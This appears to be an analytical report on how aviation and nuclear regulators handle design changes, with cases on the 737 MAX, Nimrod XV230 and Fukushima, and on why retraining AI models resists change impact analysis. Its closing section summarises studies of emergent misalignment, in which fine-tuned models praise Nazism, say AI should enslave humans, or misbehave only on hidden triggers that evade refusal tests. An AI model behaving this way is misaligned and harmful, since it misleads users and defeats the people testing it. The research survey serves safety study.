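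The first version of MCAS was for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, test flights revealed poor handling near a stall at low speed as well, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It raised the limit to 2.5 degrees because a control surface must move further at low speed to have the same effect. Boeing also removed the g-force condition, so one faulty angle-of-attack sensor could now activate the system. If the false reading persisted, MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilots corrected the stabiliser's position. The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation separately, so the total movement could be much larger.

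Boeing had classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as a major failure, meaning it would add to the pilots' work without overwhelming them. The classification affected the design because a single sensor can be acceptable when the worst result is major, but no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and counter the movement within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing kept the classification after that session and again after the 2016 expansion.

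The US National Transportation Safety Board later found that, in the simulator tests supporting this classification, Boeing had moved the stabiliser without simulating the sensor fault that might cause the movement. A real fault would also shake the control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the pilots would have much more to work out in those four seconds.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported that FAA flight-test staff knew of the expansion of MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training said they did not. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX appears to have learnt of it in a simulator in November 2016, eight months after asking the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An FAA spokesman said in 2019 that the expansion had not triggered another safety assessment because it did not affect high-speed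 cruise, which the agency considered the most critical phase of flight.

At a June 2013 meeting, Boeing staff raised a concern that calling MCAS a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training, according to minutes later published by a House of Representatives committee. They favoured describing it outside the company as an addition to an existing system that adjusts the stabiliser. The description of a change can influence how closely a regulator examines it, and Boeing had a financial reason to prefer the one that made this change seem smaller.

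On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A replacement sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high, and the pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control. That December, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a correction. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019, another false reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing 157 people.

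Indonesian investigators named nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor, a repair shop's poor calibration of that sensor and the airline's failure to pass on a report of similar trouble the day before. A panel of the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that Boeing had never presented MCAS to the FAA as a complete, integrated function. Separate groups received "fragmented" information about it, so few people could have seen its full implications. The House committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy and what it called grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. Boeing and the FAA both still maintained that the aircraft had complied with the regulations, which the committee argued was evidence that the regulations were flawed.

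The committee also described a failure of ordinary configuration management. The approved design included an alert to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. Because of a software mistake, the alert worked only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional display, and most had not. Boeing discovered this in August 2017, decided that safety did not depend on the alert, and scheduled the fix for a 2020 software update. It kept delivering aircraft that did not match their type design and told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash.

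MCAS had no such mismatch. The software did what Boeing's requirements specified, so perfect labels and baselines would not have prevented either crash. The connection between a changed requirement and the safety assessment failed. DO-178C depends on that connection, but the aircraft's manufacturer has to maintain it.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Applicants must now give the FAA the details and failure modes of any system that changes an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and must describe the system in the pilots' manuals. Before the FAA can delegate the review of a safety assessment, it must check the assessment's assumptions about human behaviour. It must also set milestones during certification to assess whether a system has changed enough to count as novel. The milestones address what went wrong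 with MCAS most directly, but they will help only if FAA staff have time to do a proper review at each one.

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time both show a steep angle, and never pushes harder than pilots can counter with the control column.

### Nimrod XV230

The Nimrod was a British maritime patrol aircraft that entered service with the Royal Air Force (RAF) in 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air and exploded before the crew could land, killing all 14 people on board. The government asked Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why, and he reported in October 2009.

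Haddon-Cave traced the fire to three design decisions taken over about twenty years:

- **1969.** The original design included a duct to carry very hot air across the aircraft from one engine to start another. It ran through a compartment beside a fuel tank, where fuel could collect. The compartment had no fire detector or extinguisher.
- **1979.** Engineers added a cooling unit for the electronics of a new version, the MR2. It drew hot air through the same duct, which had previously been hot only briefly and now stayed hot for long periods in flight.
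- **1989.** The RAF made air-to-air refuelling equipment permanent, after fitting it in a hurry for the Falklands War in 1982. Refuelling in flight made it more likely that a tank would overflow and that fuel would run along the fuselage.

On XV230, fuel reached the compartment from either an overflow or a leaking pipe joint, and probably ignited on a part of the duct where the insulation left hot metal exposed. The duct, the cooling unit and the refuelling equipment belonged to different systems, and nobody had properly examined how they interacted.

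The safety case should have assessed the three design features together. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team prepared it between 2001 and 2005, when all three had been in place for more than a decade. They looked for hazards zone by zone, including in the compartment where the fire began. However, they rated a fuel leak as "improbable", meaning that it might happen to one or two aircraft in the life of the fleet. The RAF's board of inquiry found that the fleet had averaged about 40 leaks a year between 2000 and 2005.

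Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004 with over 40% of the hazards still open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without adequate checks. Haddon-Cave blamed a general belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, which reduced the analysis to documenting a conclusion people already held. In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227, and damaged the aircraft, but this did not prompt a proper reassessment. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have found the danger and saved XV230.

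### Changes judged one at a time

The Nimrod and the 737 MAX both became more dangerous through changes that seemed acceptable to the people who approved them. An engineer working on the Nimrod's refuelling system had no obvious reason to study its air-conditioning. At Boeing, extending MCAS to low speeds looked like a modest addition to a known function, and removing the g-force condition seemed a natural part of that extension. Because MCAS relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly, these changes allowed a single fault to crash the aircraft.

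Change impact analysis starts with a change and follows the connections that engineers have recorded. It would find the overspeed warning in the rudder example because the warning and the rudder limit use the same number. It is much less likely to find a link between two systems that share only a compartment, or to predict how pilots will respond to several alarms at once. To find those problems, somebody has to periodically examine how the whole aircraft, as it now stands, could fail, without starting from the latest change. The international panel on the MAX recommended such evaluations. eCFR already requires the FAA to consider a change together with all previous relevant changes, but only when deciding whether the change is significant enough for newer rules to apply.

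Judging changes separately does not fully explain these failures. Haddon-Cave thought the Nimrod's hot duct had been a serious flaw since the day it was fitted. Boeing had a warning about pilots' reaction times in 2012, before it expanded MCAS. In both cases, a closer review of the original design might have been enough to catch the problem.

The two cases also call for different remedies. Boeing expanded MCAS within a single development programme, before the FAA had certified the aircraft, and people at the company knew exactly what had changed. Boeing needed to tell the FAA about the changes and reopen its safety assessment when the limit rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Nimrod's changes accumulated in service over two decades, and by 2001 probably nobody knew the whole history. The Ministry of Defence, which both operated the aircraft and judged its safety, ordered a review of the whole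 aircraft, but the people who carried it out expected to find nothing serious.

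## When do nuclear and aviation regulators fix safety requirements, and when do they reopen them?

A new airliner or reactor can take ten years to develop, and in that time its regulator investigates accidents and amends its safety requirements. Designers would struggle to finish anything if every amendment applied immediately, but if none ever applied, an aircraft still in production could be meeting the standards of fifty years ago. Nuclear and aviation regulators therefore fix the requirements for a design on a stated date and reserve certain grounds for reopening them. They differ on the grounds and on who has to prove that a new requirement is worth its cost.

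### The certification basis of an aircraft

The date of the manufacturer's application normally fixes an aircraft's certification basis. The design must meet the airworthiness rules in force that day, and the manufacturer can choose whether to adopt most later amendments.

Applying early locks in older rules only for a limited time. Under eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, an application to change an airliner's certificate lasts five years, and an application to change any other certificate lasts three. The FAA applies the same limits to new types, although a manufacturer can ask for longer when it applies. An applicant that runs out of time can either start again under the current rules or extend the application and choose a new date for the rules it must meet. For an airliner, that date can be no more than five years before approval. A company that applies in March 2020 for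 an airliner approval and receives it in March 2027 would therefore have to meet the rules of March 2022 or later.

When existing rules do not cover a novel or unusual feature, the FAA writes special conditions, which are extra requirements for that design, to provide the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. For example, the Boeing 787 used large lithium-ion batteries, but the FAA had written its battery rules for older types. In 2007 the agency issued special conditions for the 787, one of which required the batteries to be designed to prevent any uncontrolled, self-sustaining rise in temperature or pressure.

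In January 2013, batteries overheated on two 787s within ten days, one parked at Boston and the other in flight over Japan. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Boston fire, concluded that Boeing had not designed for the worst effects of a short circuit inside a single cell, and that the FAA had missed this during certification. The special condition, issued six years earlier, covered the right danger, but Boeing and the FAA misjudged what evidence would show that the battery met it. That judgment is harder to make for a technology with little service history.

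### Later rules for old designs

Until 2000, a manufacturer that changed an existing aircraft could usually keep following the rules in the aircraft's original certificate. The FAA reversed that default because companies were launching fewer completely new designs and repeatedly changing old ones, according to its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*. A 2013 FAA notice with the same title adds that these small changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original product.

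Under the changed product rule, a design change and the areas it affects must meet the rules in force when the manufacturer applies for approval. The manufacturer may use an older version of a rule if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, if the change does not affect the area in question, or if meeting the newer version would be impractical or would not contribute materially to safety. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The requirements are less strict for small aircraft.

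Suppose a company converts a passenger airliner, certified under the rules of 1995, into a freighter. The original engineers assumed that the cabin would hold people, so the change is significant. The new cargo door, the strengthened floor and the fire protection must meet today's rules. The unchanged engines can stay under the 1995 rules. If meeting the current standard for the fuselage around the door would require rebuilding the whole nose for a trivial gain, the company can ask to use an earlier version, but not one older than the version in the original certificate.

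The exceptions are open to dispute, since a company benefits from taking a narrow view of what its change affects and a broad view of what is impractical. Boeing used them to keep an older style of crew alerting in the 737 MAX, a derivative of a 1967 design. After the MAX crashes, Congress ordered a review of the rule. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2026), which the FAA chartered in April 2024, had separate groups studying affected areas and the exception for impracticality. It made 14 recommendations that December and was still adding to them in July 2026.

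The changed product rule applies only when somebody wants to change an aircraft. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive, after which those aircraft may fly only as the directive allows. A directive can require an inspection, a new part or a limit on operations. It can also ground a fleet, as an emergency directive did to US 787s in January 2013. They returned to service after Boeing put more insulation between the battery cells and enclosed each battery in a steel box that vents outside the aircraft.

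An aircraft can meet every rule in its certification basis and still receive a directive. If the directive requires a design change, the certificate holder must submit that change when the FAA asks. If service experience suggests a worthwhile improvement to an aircraft that is already safe, the holder "may" submit it under the eCFR.

For hazards between these extremes, the FAA can write a rule that applies to existing aircraft as well as new ones. It did so after a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. The FAA issued many directives to remove possible sources of sparks, but it took until 2008 to require airlines to make the vapour in existing airliners' tanks less flammable, and it gave them about nine years to finish.

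### The US backfit rule

Nuclear regulators call a new requirement for an approved plant a backfit. eCFR's *Backfitting* (10 CFR 50.109) defines the term to include changes to a plant's equipment or design, and to the procedures or organisation needed to run it. A backfit can come from a new regulation or from NRC staff adopting a new interpretation of an existing one. If the definition left out new interpretations, staff could use them to reopen settled questions without changing the regulation.

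Before imposing a backfit, the NRC must normally show that the change would substantially increase overall protection and that this increase would justify the direct and indirect costs at the plant concerned. The analysis can cover the risk to the public, workers' radiation exposure while installing the equipment, the cost of shutting the plant down, and any danger from making the plant more complicated.

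The test does not apply in three cases:

- **Compliance.** The plant does not meet its licence, the existing rules or the owner's written commitments.
- **Adequate protection.** The change is necessary to give the public adequate protection.
- **Redefinition.** The NRC is deciding afresh what level of protection counts as adequate.

A plant must provide adequate protection regardless of cost. Cost can affect only how the plant does so, which the owner ordinarily chooses. This limit dates from 1987, when a federal appeals court struck down an earlier version of the rule because it seemed to let the NRC consider costs even when setting adequate-protection requirements. The NRC issued the rule's present structure in 1988.

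Neither the law nor the rule defines "adequate" protection numerically, so a lot depends on how the commissioners classify a safety measure. They need no cost analysis if they call it necessary for adequate protection, but if they call it an improvement on protection that is already adequate, the analysis may rule it out.

### Finality for certified designs

A reactor design that the NRC has certified is better protected against changes than a single plant is. eCFR's *Finality of standard design certifications* lists seven grounds for changing one. The NRC may make the design comply with the rules in force when it was certified, secure adequate protection, correct material errors, or add details that inspectors will need later. It may also make a change that reduces unnecessary burden while maintaining protection, substantially increases safety at a justified cost, or makes plants using the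 design more alike. It must consult the public, and the change applies to every plant that uses the design. To impose a change on only one plant, the NRC needs both special circumstances and a problem with compliance or adequate protection.

Recent reforms have made approvals last longer. In 1989, the NRC set the term of design certifications at 15 years so that operating experience could accumulate before renewal. The NRC's *Revising the Duration of Design Certifications* (2025) extended the term to 40 years from September 2025, because companies were applying for renewal before their designs had any operating experience to report. Two certifications had already lapsed because nobody applied to renew them in time. The NRC expects the extension to save about $57 million and says that safety will not suffer, since it can still change a design on any of the seven grounds. However, the extension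 removes the design review that renewal required after 15 years.

Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for demanding design changes once construction has begun. The agency responded in July 2026 with a proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, that would tighten the requirements slightly. It would delete standardization from the seven grounds and keep the other six, including adequate protection and substantial safety gains.

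Plant owners would gain more, because they could depart from many Tier 1 design descriptions without approval if the change passed tests like those in 10 CFR 50.59. The NRC bases this on its experience with Vogtle 3 and 4, two AP1000 reactors in Georgia whose owner needed nearly 200 licence amendments during construction. The NRC never refused the owner a Tier 1 exemption solely because it would make the plants less standard.

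The seven grounds were still in force in mid-July 2026. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, hoped the commissioners would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The agency completed its first major reactor rule under the order in late October. That rule lets applicants use evidence from government demonstration reactors, according to gHale (2026) in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*.

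The NRC has meanwhile made some of its regulations less permanent. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026) describes a rule under which several regulations will expire in January 2027 if their conditions for expiry are met. Some future regulations will carry expiry dates no more than five years out. A reactor vendor may therefore hold a 40-year certificate while some related regulations come up for review every five years.

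### Britain's open-ended duty

Britain has no backfit rule. The ALARP duty applies for as long as a plant operates, so a measure that was too expensive ten years ago becomes compulsory once its cost falls far enough or the risk turns out to be large enough to justify it.

Condition 15 of the nuclear site licence requires operators to review their safety cases periodically and systematically. They carry out a major review about every ten years, in which they compare the plant with modern standards, examine how it has aged and what has happened at similar plants, and identify improvements. They must make the improvements that are reasonably practicable and justify leaving the remaining gaps, but they do not have to bring a 1980s reactor fully up to the standard of a new one.

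Suppose an improvement would cost $10 million and prevent harm that engineers value at $4 million. The NRC would have trouble imposing it, because the cost exceeds the benefit. In Britain, the operator could refuse it only by showing that the cost was *grossly* out of proportion to the benefit. Official evidence to the Sizewell B public inquiry in the 1980s suggested that this meant costs of about twice the benefits if the risk to the public was low, and about ten times if it was high. Here the ratio is 2.5, so the operator could probably refuse if the risk was low but not if it was high.

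The systems also differ over small improvements. If a change costs $100,000 and brings $200,000 in benefits, a British operator should make it. The NRC could not normally require it, because a gain of that size would hardly count as a substantial increase in protection.

### What changed after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and cut off nearly all its electricity. Three reactors melted down. The plant's original approval in the 1960s had assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres. Its owner, TEPCO, later raised the estimate to about 6 metres, and in 2008 its staff calculated that a wave could exceed 15 metres, but TEPCO had not built new defences by the time of the accident. Japanese regulators had no general legal power to make existing plants meet newer standards until parliament gave them one in 2012.

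The US and British regulators both concluded that their countries' nuclear plants could keep running, and asked operators for more protection against extreme floods and earthquakes.

In March 2012 the NRC ordered every American plant to prepare for all reactors on its site simultaneously losing mains power, backup AC power and their normal source of cooling water. Operators bought portable pumps and generators, stored some on site and set up shared depots for the rest. The NRC decided that adequate protection required this, so it did not have to compare costs with benefits. It used the same ground to order reliable vents, which let operators release pressure before a containment fails, for 31 reactors with containment buildings similar to those at Fukushima.

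Another order required better instruments to measure the water level in spent fuel pools, because nobody at Fukushima had been able to tell whether the fuel was still under water. The commissioners cited extraordinary circumstances and exempted the order from both the backfit rule and the finality of certified designs, without settling on any of the rule's exceptions. The instruments were a sensible purchase, but owners can rely on the backfit rule less than its wording implies, because the regulator can suspend it after a disaster.

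NRC staff recommended fitting the vents with filters to trap radioactive material, at roughly $15 million a reactor. Under the ordinary test, the filters had to be a substantial improvement at a justified cost. The staff acknowledged that the calculated benefits alone did not cover the cost and relied partly on benefits that are hard to price, such as avoiding long-term land contamination. In 2013 the commissioners instead ordered vents that would still work after the reactor core had been damaged, which they found met the test. They dropped work on a filter requirement in 2015.

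The NRC put its emergency orders into permanent regulations in 2019. Its staff had wanted operators to protect the portable equipment against the latest estimates of floods and earthquakes at each site. The commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement and let the agency decide plant by plant whether a worse estimate justified a backfit.

After the Fukushima accident, the British government asked Mike Weightman, then the chief nuclear inspector, to report on the lessons. Weightman made 38 recommendations in October 2011. The Office for Nuclear Regulation could pursue them with operators without a new rule, because operators already had to consider whether each improvement was reasonably practicable. EDF, which ran most of the operating reactors, spent about £200 million on measures such as flood protection and mobile equipment. Its engineers also found that the shingle bank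 protecting Dungeness B from the sea was weaker than they had thought. In 2013 the company shut the station's reactors for about two months while it built a flood wall.

Both countries ended up keeping lorries loaded with pumps and generators a safe distance from their reactors. After an accident on that scale, political will seems to have mattered more than the legal route to a new requirement. The two systems probably differ more in years without a major accident, when it is less clear whether a moderately expensive improvement is worth having.

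### The dispute over finality

The usual argument for fixing requirements is that owners spend billions on a reactor before it sells any electricity, and lenders want some assurance that the regulator will not demand a redesign halfway through. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American companies with half-built plants had to rework finished parts to meet new requirements, and paid interest while they did it.

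Those who favour regular reopening can answer that investors need a timetable more than a promise that requirements will never change. A British operator does not know what its next ten-year review will find, but it knows when the review is due and can set money aside. This answer is persuasive for a plant that already has an income, but much weaker for one under construction, where a late change can hold up thousands of workers.

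Supporters of finality also want plants to be alike. In a 1987 policy statement, the NRC argued that standard designs help safety by concentrating effort on a few approaches and by improving training and maintenance. Regulators lose those benefits if they keep reopening requirements one plant at a time. But the NRC can change the certified design, and it points out that plants stay alike when a change applies to all of them. Vogtle's owner requested most of its departures from the certified design for its own reasons, so limiting the regulator's demands would not have kept that design fixed.

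Predictability also helps regulators, because inspectors who can treat a question as settled have time for new ones. Companies can plan their evidence around known requirements. Critics reply that a settled answer may rest on an old estimate, as the tsunami height assumed at Fukushima did. British regulators deal with this by keeping the approval in force while engineers check whether the safety case is still right, so the operator has a stable case to work from.

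Another argument for letting old aircraft designs keep old rules is that if replacing one component meant bringing the whole aircraft up to the latest standard, many owners would keep the old component, even when the new one was safer. The exceptions in the changed product rule avoid this, but they also make it cheaper to modify an old design than to start a new one. The FAA tried to correct this imbalance in 2000 and has only partly succeeded.

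The main objection to finality is that it preserves old hazards. Its defenders point out that airworthiness directives and the adequate protection exception let regulators act as soon as they find a real danger. This is a good answer for known dangers, but someone has to find them first. TEPCO had a calculation showing the tsunami danger at Fukushima in 2008, but nothing required the company to act on it by a set date. Periodic reviews force people to look, but they take years of engineering work, and the Nimrod Review showed that reviewers who expect a system to be safe may find little.

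American plants have no equivalent of the ten-year review. Instead, the NRC inspects plants continuously and studies problems as they emerge. When an owner renews a licence, the safety review covers mainly ageing equipment and mostly does not reopen the original requirements. Renewals now last up to 20 years. The July 2026 proposal would allow up to 40, leaving even fewer fixed dates for checking an old plant.

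## Why is a retrained model hard to treat as a small change?

The change procedures of nuclear and aviation regulators depend on being able to identify what a change affects. In the rudder example, engineers could trace a new averaging period to the overspeed warning because the software had separate parts with recorded connections. Each part also existed to meet a written requirement, so the engineers could follow the altered code to its requirement, then to the tests, and then to the claims in the safety assessment. Tests of parts that the trace did not reach were still valid.

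This method fails at the first step for version 2 of the runway network, which was retrained with snow images, because nearly every weight changed. No individual weight has a requirement, because training adjusted them all together to reduce the total error, and one weight may help to detect both a deer on dry tarmac and a wheel in the snow. The only requirement that traces to the file is the one for the whole network, to detect at least 99% of obstacles. Under change impact analysis, any retraining, however slight, may therefore affect anything the network does, which puts all the test evidence in doubt.

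### Changing anything changes everything

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls the problem the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input to a model begin to follow a different pattern, for example, retraining may alter how much the model relies on all the others. Adding an input, selecting different data or adjusting the training settings can have the same effect. In ordinary software, programmers limit the effects of a change by dividing the program into modules with strict boundaries. Sculley and colleagues thought this would be hard to do in machine learning, because developers use it when they cannot write down the behaviour they want as rules.

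Suppose version 1 of the runway network relied partly on brightness, because a bright patch on dark tarmac was nearly always an object. In the new snow images, bright patches are everywhere and usually harmless, so fine-tuning makes the network rely less on brightness. Version 2 could then be worse at spotting white plastic sheeting on a dry runway in July, and someone reviewing a change about snow would be unlikely to check for that.

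Chance also affects the result of retraining. When a developer trains a network from scratch, the weights start at random values and the training images are presented in a random order. A number called the random seed determines both. Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, but the order still matters because each batch of images adjusts the weights left by the previous batch. Two runs on the same images can reach nearly the same average score and fail on different images. Recording the seed and the order is good configuration management, and the makers should do it because it helps them rebuild version 2 exactly, but they cannot use that record to predict what version 2 will get wrong.

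The CACE slogan ("Changing Anything Changes Everything") is too strong if taken literally. Sculley and colleagues based it on experience and gave no measurements, and later researchers have found that most of a model's answers stay the same after an update. But nobody can say beforehand which answers will change.

### Parts that rely on the old errors

Retraining can also cause problems in equipment that nobody has changed. The runway network gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and the alarm sounds when the score exceeds a set threshold. Suppose version 1 gave a truck in plain view only 0.5, and its scores were generally low, so the makers set the threshold at 0.3. Version 2 scores everything higher. The truck now gets 0.9, but a streak of tyre rubber goes from 0.2 to 0.35 and sets off the alarm. The makers' detection test would not reveal these false alarms, because every test image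 contains an obstacle.

Sculley and colleagues point out that a model that takes in a badly calibrated signal has probably adapted to its errors, so the model can get worse if another team quietly corrects the signal. Developers sometimes create this kind of dependence deliberately by training a second model to correct the output of the first. After a few such layers, improving any one model can harm the whole system. The dependence may not be on record, since engineers in a hurry will use whatever output is available without telling its owners. A compiler can list which pieces of code depend on each other, but tools that do this for data were much rarer when Sculley and colleagues wrote. They suggest keeping a frozen copy of a signal until somebody has fully checked its replacement, although the copy may go out of date in the meantime.

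### Two hundred new errors

On the original test of 10,000 clear-weather images, version 1 missed 80 obstacles and version 2 missed 50. The totals do not show how many of those 50 version 1 had detected, which could be anywhere from none to all.

The makers therefore build a harder test from 10,000 images from the first year in service, including snow, low sun and half-hidden objects. Version 1 misses 500 obstacles and version 2 misses 400. The makers then compare the two versions image by image.

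| | Version 2 detects | Version 2 misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 detects | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Version 1 misses | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

Version 2 corrected 300 of version 1's errors and made 200 new ones. Researchers call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of test cases that are negative flips, here 2%. If the two versions made their errors independently, 95% of version 2's errors, or 380, would be on images that version 1 got right. The actual number is about half that, so version 2 has kept much of version 1's behaviour.

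The flips are more dangerous if they have something in common. If 150 of them are white objects on dry tarmac, version 2 is worse than version 1 for any airport where builders use plastic sheeting. Pilots who have flown with version 1 for a year may also know roughly what it tends to miss, and some of that knowledge is wrong for version 2.

Real updates can also raise a model's average score while making it worse at many individual questions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics to successive versions of two small language models, asking each question ten times. Between Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, the average score rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the model became reliably better at 15.3% of the questions and reliably worse at 12.7%. For half of the questions that changed, the number of correct answers out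 of ten shifted by about nine or more. Qwen 3 scored lower than its predecessor in law, and Meta's Llama 3.1 scored lower than its predecessor in physics. For the Llama models, asking each question only once missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes it did flag were noise.

One of Cacioli's statistical checks could not rule out chance as the reason for the number of Qwen's losses, but chance is unlikely to explain swings that large. The models are very small by current standards, so the rates may not apply to frontier models.

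The problem also arises when developers replace one component of a larger system. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines how replacing a retriever, the component that finds relevant documents, with an independently trained one affects individual queries. It cites earlier research on search engines in which average rankings improved while some queries got worse results.

### Predicting and reducing the flips

An engineer who could predict negative flips would have something close to an impact analysis. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals that predict them in six updates of open language models. The old version's low confidence in an answer predicted a flip fairly well on one large set of multiple-choice questions, but barely better than chance on one set of programming problems. Comparing the two versions' outputs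 helped more with programming and difficult mathematics, though no signal worked for every task and update.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This gave a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they describe in detail, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. Most of their signals are available only once the new model exists, so testers can use them to decide where to look, but a change board cannot use them to predict what a proposed retraining will do.

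Other researchers try to prevent the flips during training, usually through distillation, in which developers train the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, especially where the old one was right. Another method is to average the outputs of several models, which reduces the random differences between training runs, but running them all takes a lot of computing power. Cacioli reports that MUSCLE, a 2024 add-on for language models, reduced negative flips by up to 40%.

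Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, tested a newer method on image recognition. Their old network had learned 500 categories, and the new one had to learn 1,000, including the original 500. Without precautions, the negative flip rate was 9.15%. The researchers added a fixed bonus to the scores of the new categories during training and removed it afterwards. To classify a picture from an old category correctly during training, the network had to score that category above the inflated new ones, so it learned to recognise the old categories by a wider margin. They also trained the network to imitate both the old network and a second one trained normally on all 1,000 categories. Together, these steps cut the rate to 6.09% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged.

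In another of their experiments, which retrained only a network's last layer, the rate fell from 7.08% to 3.26%. So the method removed between a third and a little over half of the flips. If the runway makers did equally well, they would still have roughly 90 to 130 new misses to find and explain.

A safety case would benefit more from a firm limit on flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes how researchers have included such a limit in the mathematics of training, set at zero or a small constant, and then relaxed it into a penalty balanced against other aims. The paper's own, more cautious method keeps the existing model's answers and adds only the option of declining to answer, with a threshold set to limit how many correct answers are lost. That suits a chatbot better than a runway alarm, for which declining to answer may be as bad as a miss.

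Counting flips can also miss a loss of robustness. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that a new model may still classify an image correctly but be easier than the old model to fool with a slightly altered copy of it.

### Narrow training with wide effects

Version 2 of the runway network at least does the same job as version 1, but a language model does many jobs, and retraining it for one can change how it does the others. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) recounts early research which found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training, so that it complied with harmful requests it would previously have refused.

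*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect that the researchers first reported in 2025 and call emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment about it. As expected, the retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave malicious answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, including answers that praised Nazi ideology or said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

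In control experiments by Betley and colleagues, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. They suspect that the model generalises from the apparent intent behind the answers. This makes training data harder to review, because the insecure code was identical in the harmful and harmless data.

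The usual safety tests might not have caught the problem either. The retrained models typically still refused explicitly harmful requests, so they could have passed a test of refusals. The researchers also produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word. Testers who did not know the trigger would have had little chance of finding the fault.

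Later experiments produced the effect in other ways. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight Llama model on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to about 41% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56% to 46%. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) also found the effect after reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

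The number of weights changed in retraining is a poor guide to the danger. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that misalignment appears even with the smallest kind of adapter, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a very small correction. The amount of training data is not a much better guide. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) compared different 5% subsets of a harmful data set and found that one led to a misalignment rate of 20% and another to 60%.

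Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, partly explain why training a model to misbehave on one subject can make it misbehave generally. They found that a model can learn to misbehave only on that subject, but general misbehaviour fits the training data better and is more stable, so ordinary training tends to produce it. They were able to keep the change narrow by penalising departures from the original model's behaviour.

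Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and found that stopping training early usually prevented it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the intended task. Betley and colleagues doubted that stopping early would work, because in their runs the model was still improving at the task after the misalignment appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress it, but Rao and colleagues found that such quick recoveries largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. Measured rates also change when a different judge scores the same answers.

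These objections make the size of the effect uncertain, but retraining is still hard to classify as a small or large change. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found the problem concentrated in the largest models it tested, and the results depend on details of the data that a reviewer might consider trivial. More encouragingly, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) were able to predict alignment scores after fine-tuning from the model's internal activity beforehand. A reliable version of this method would be a real impact analysis, done before the change, but at present it is a research finding about one kind of failure.

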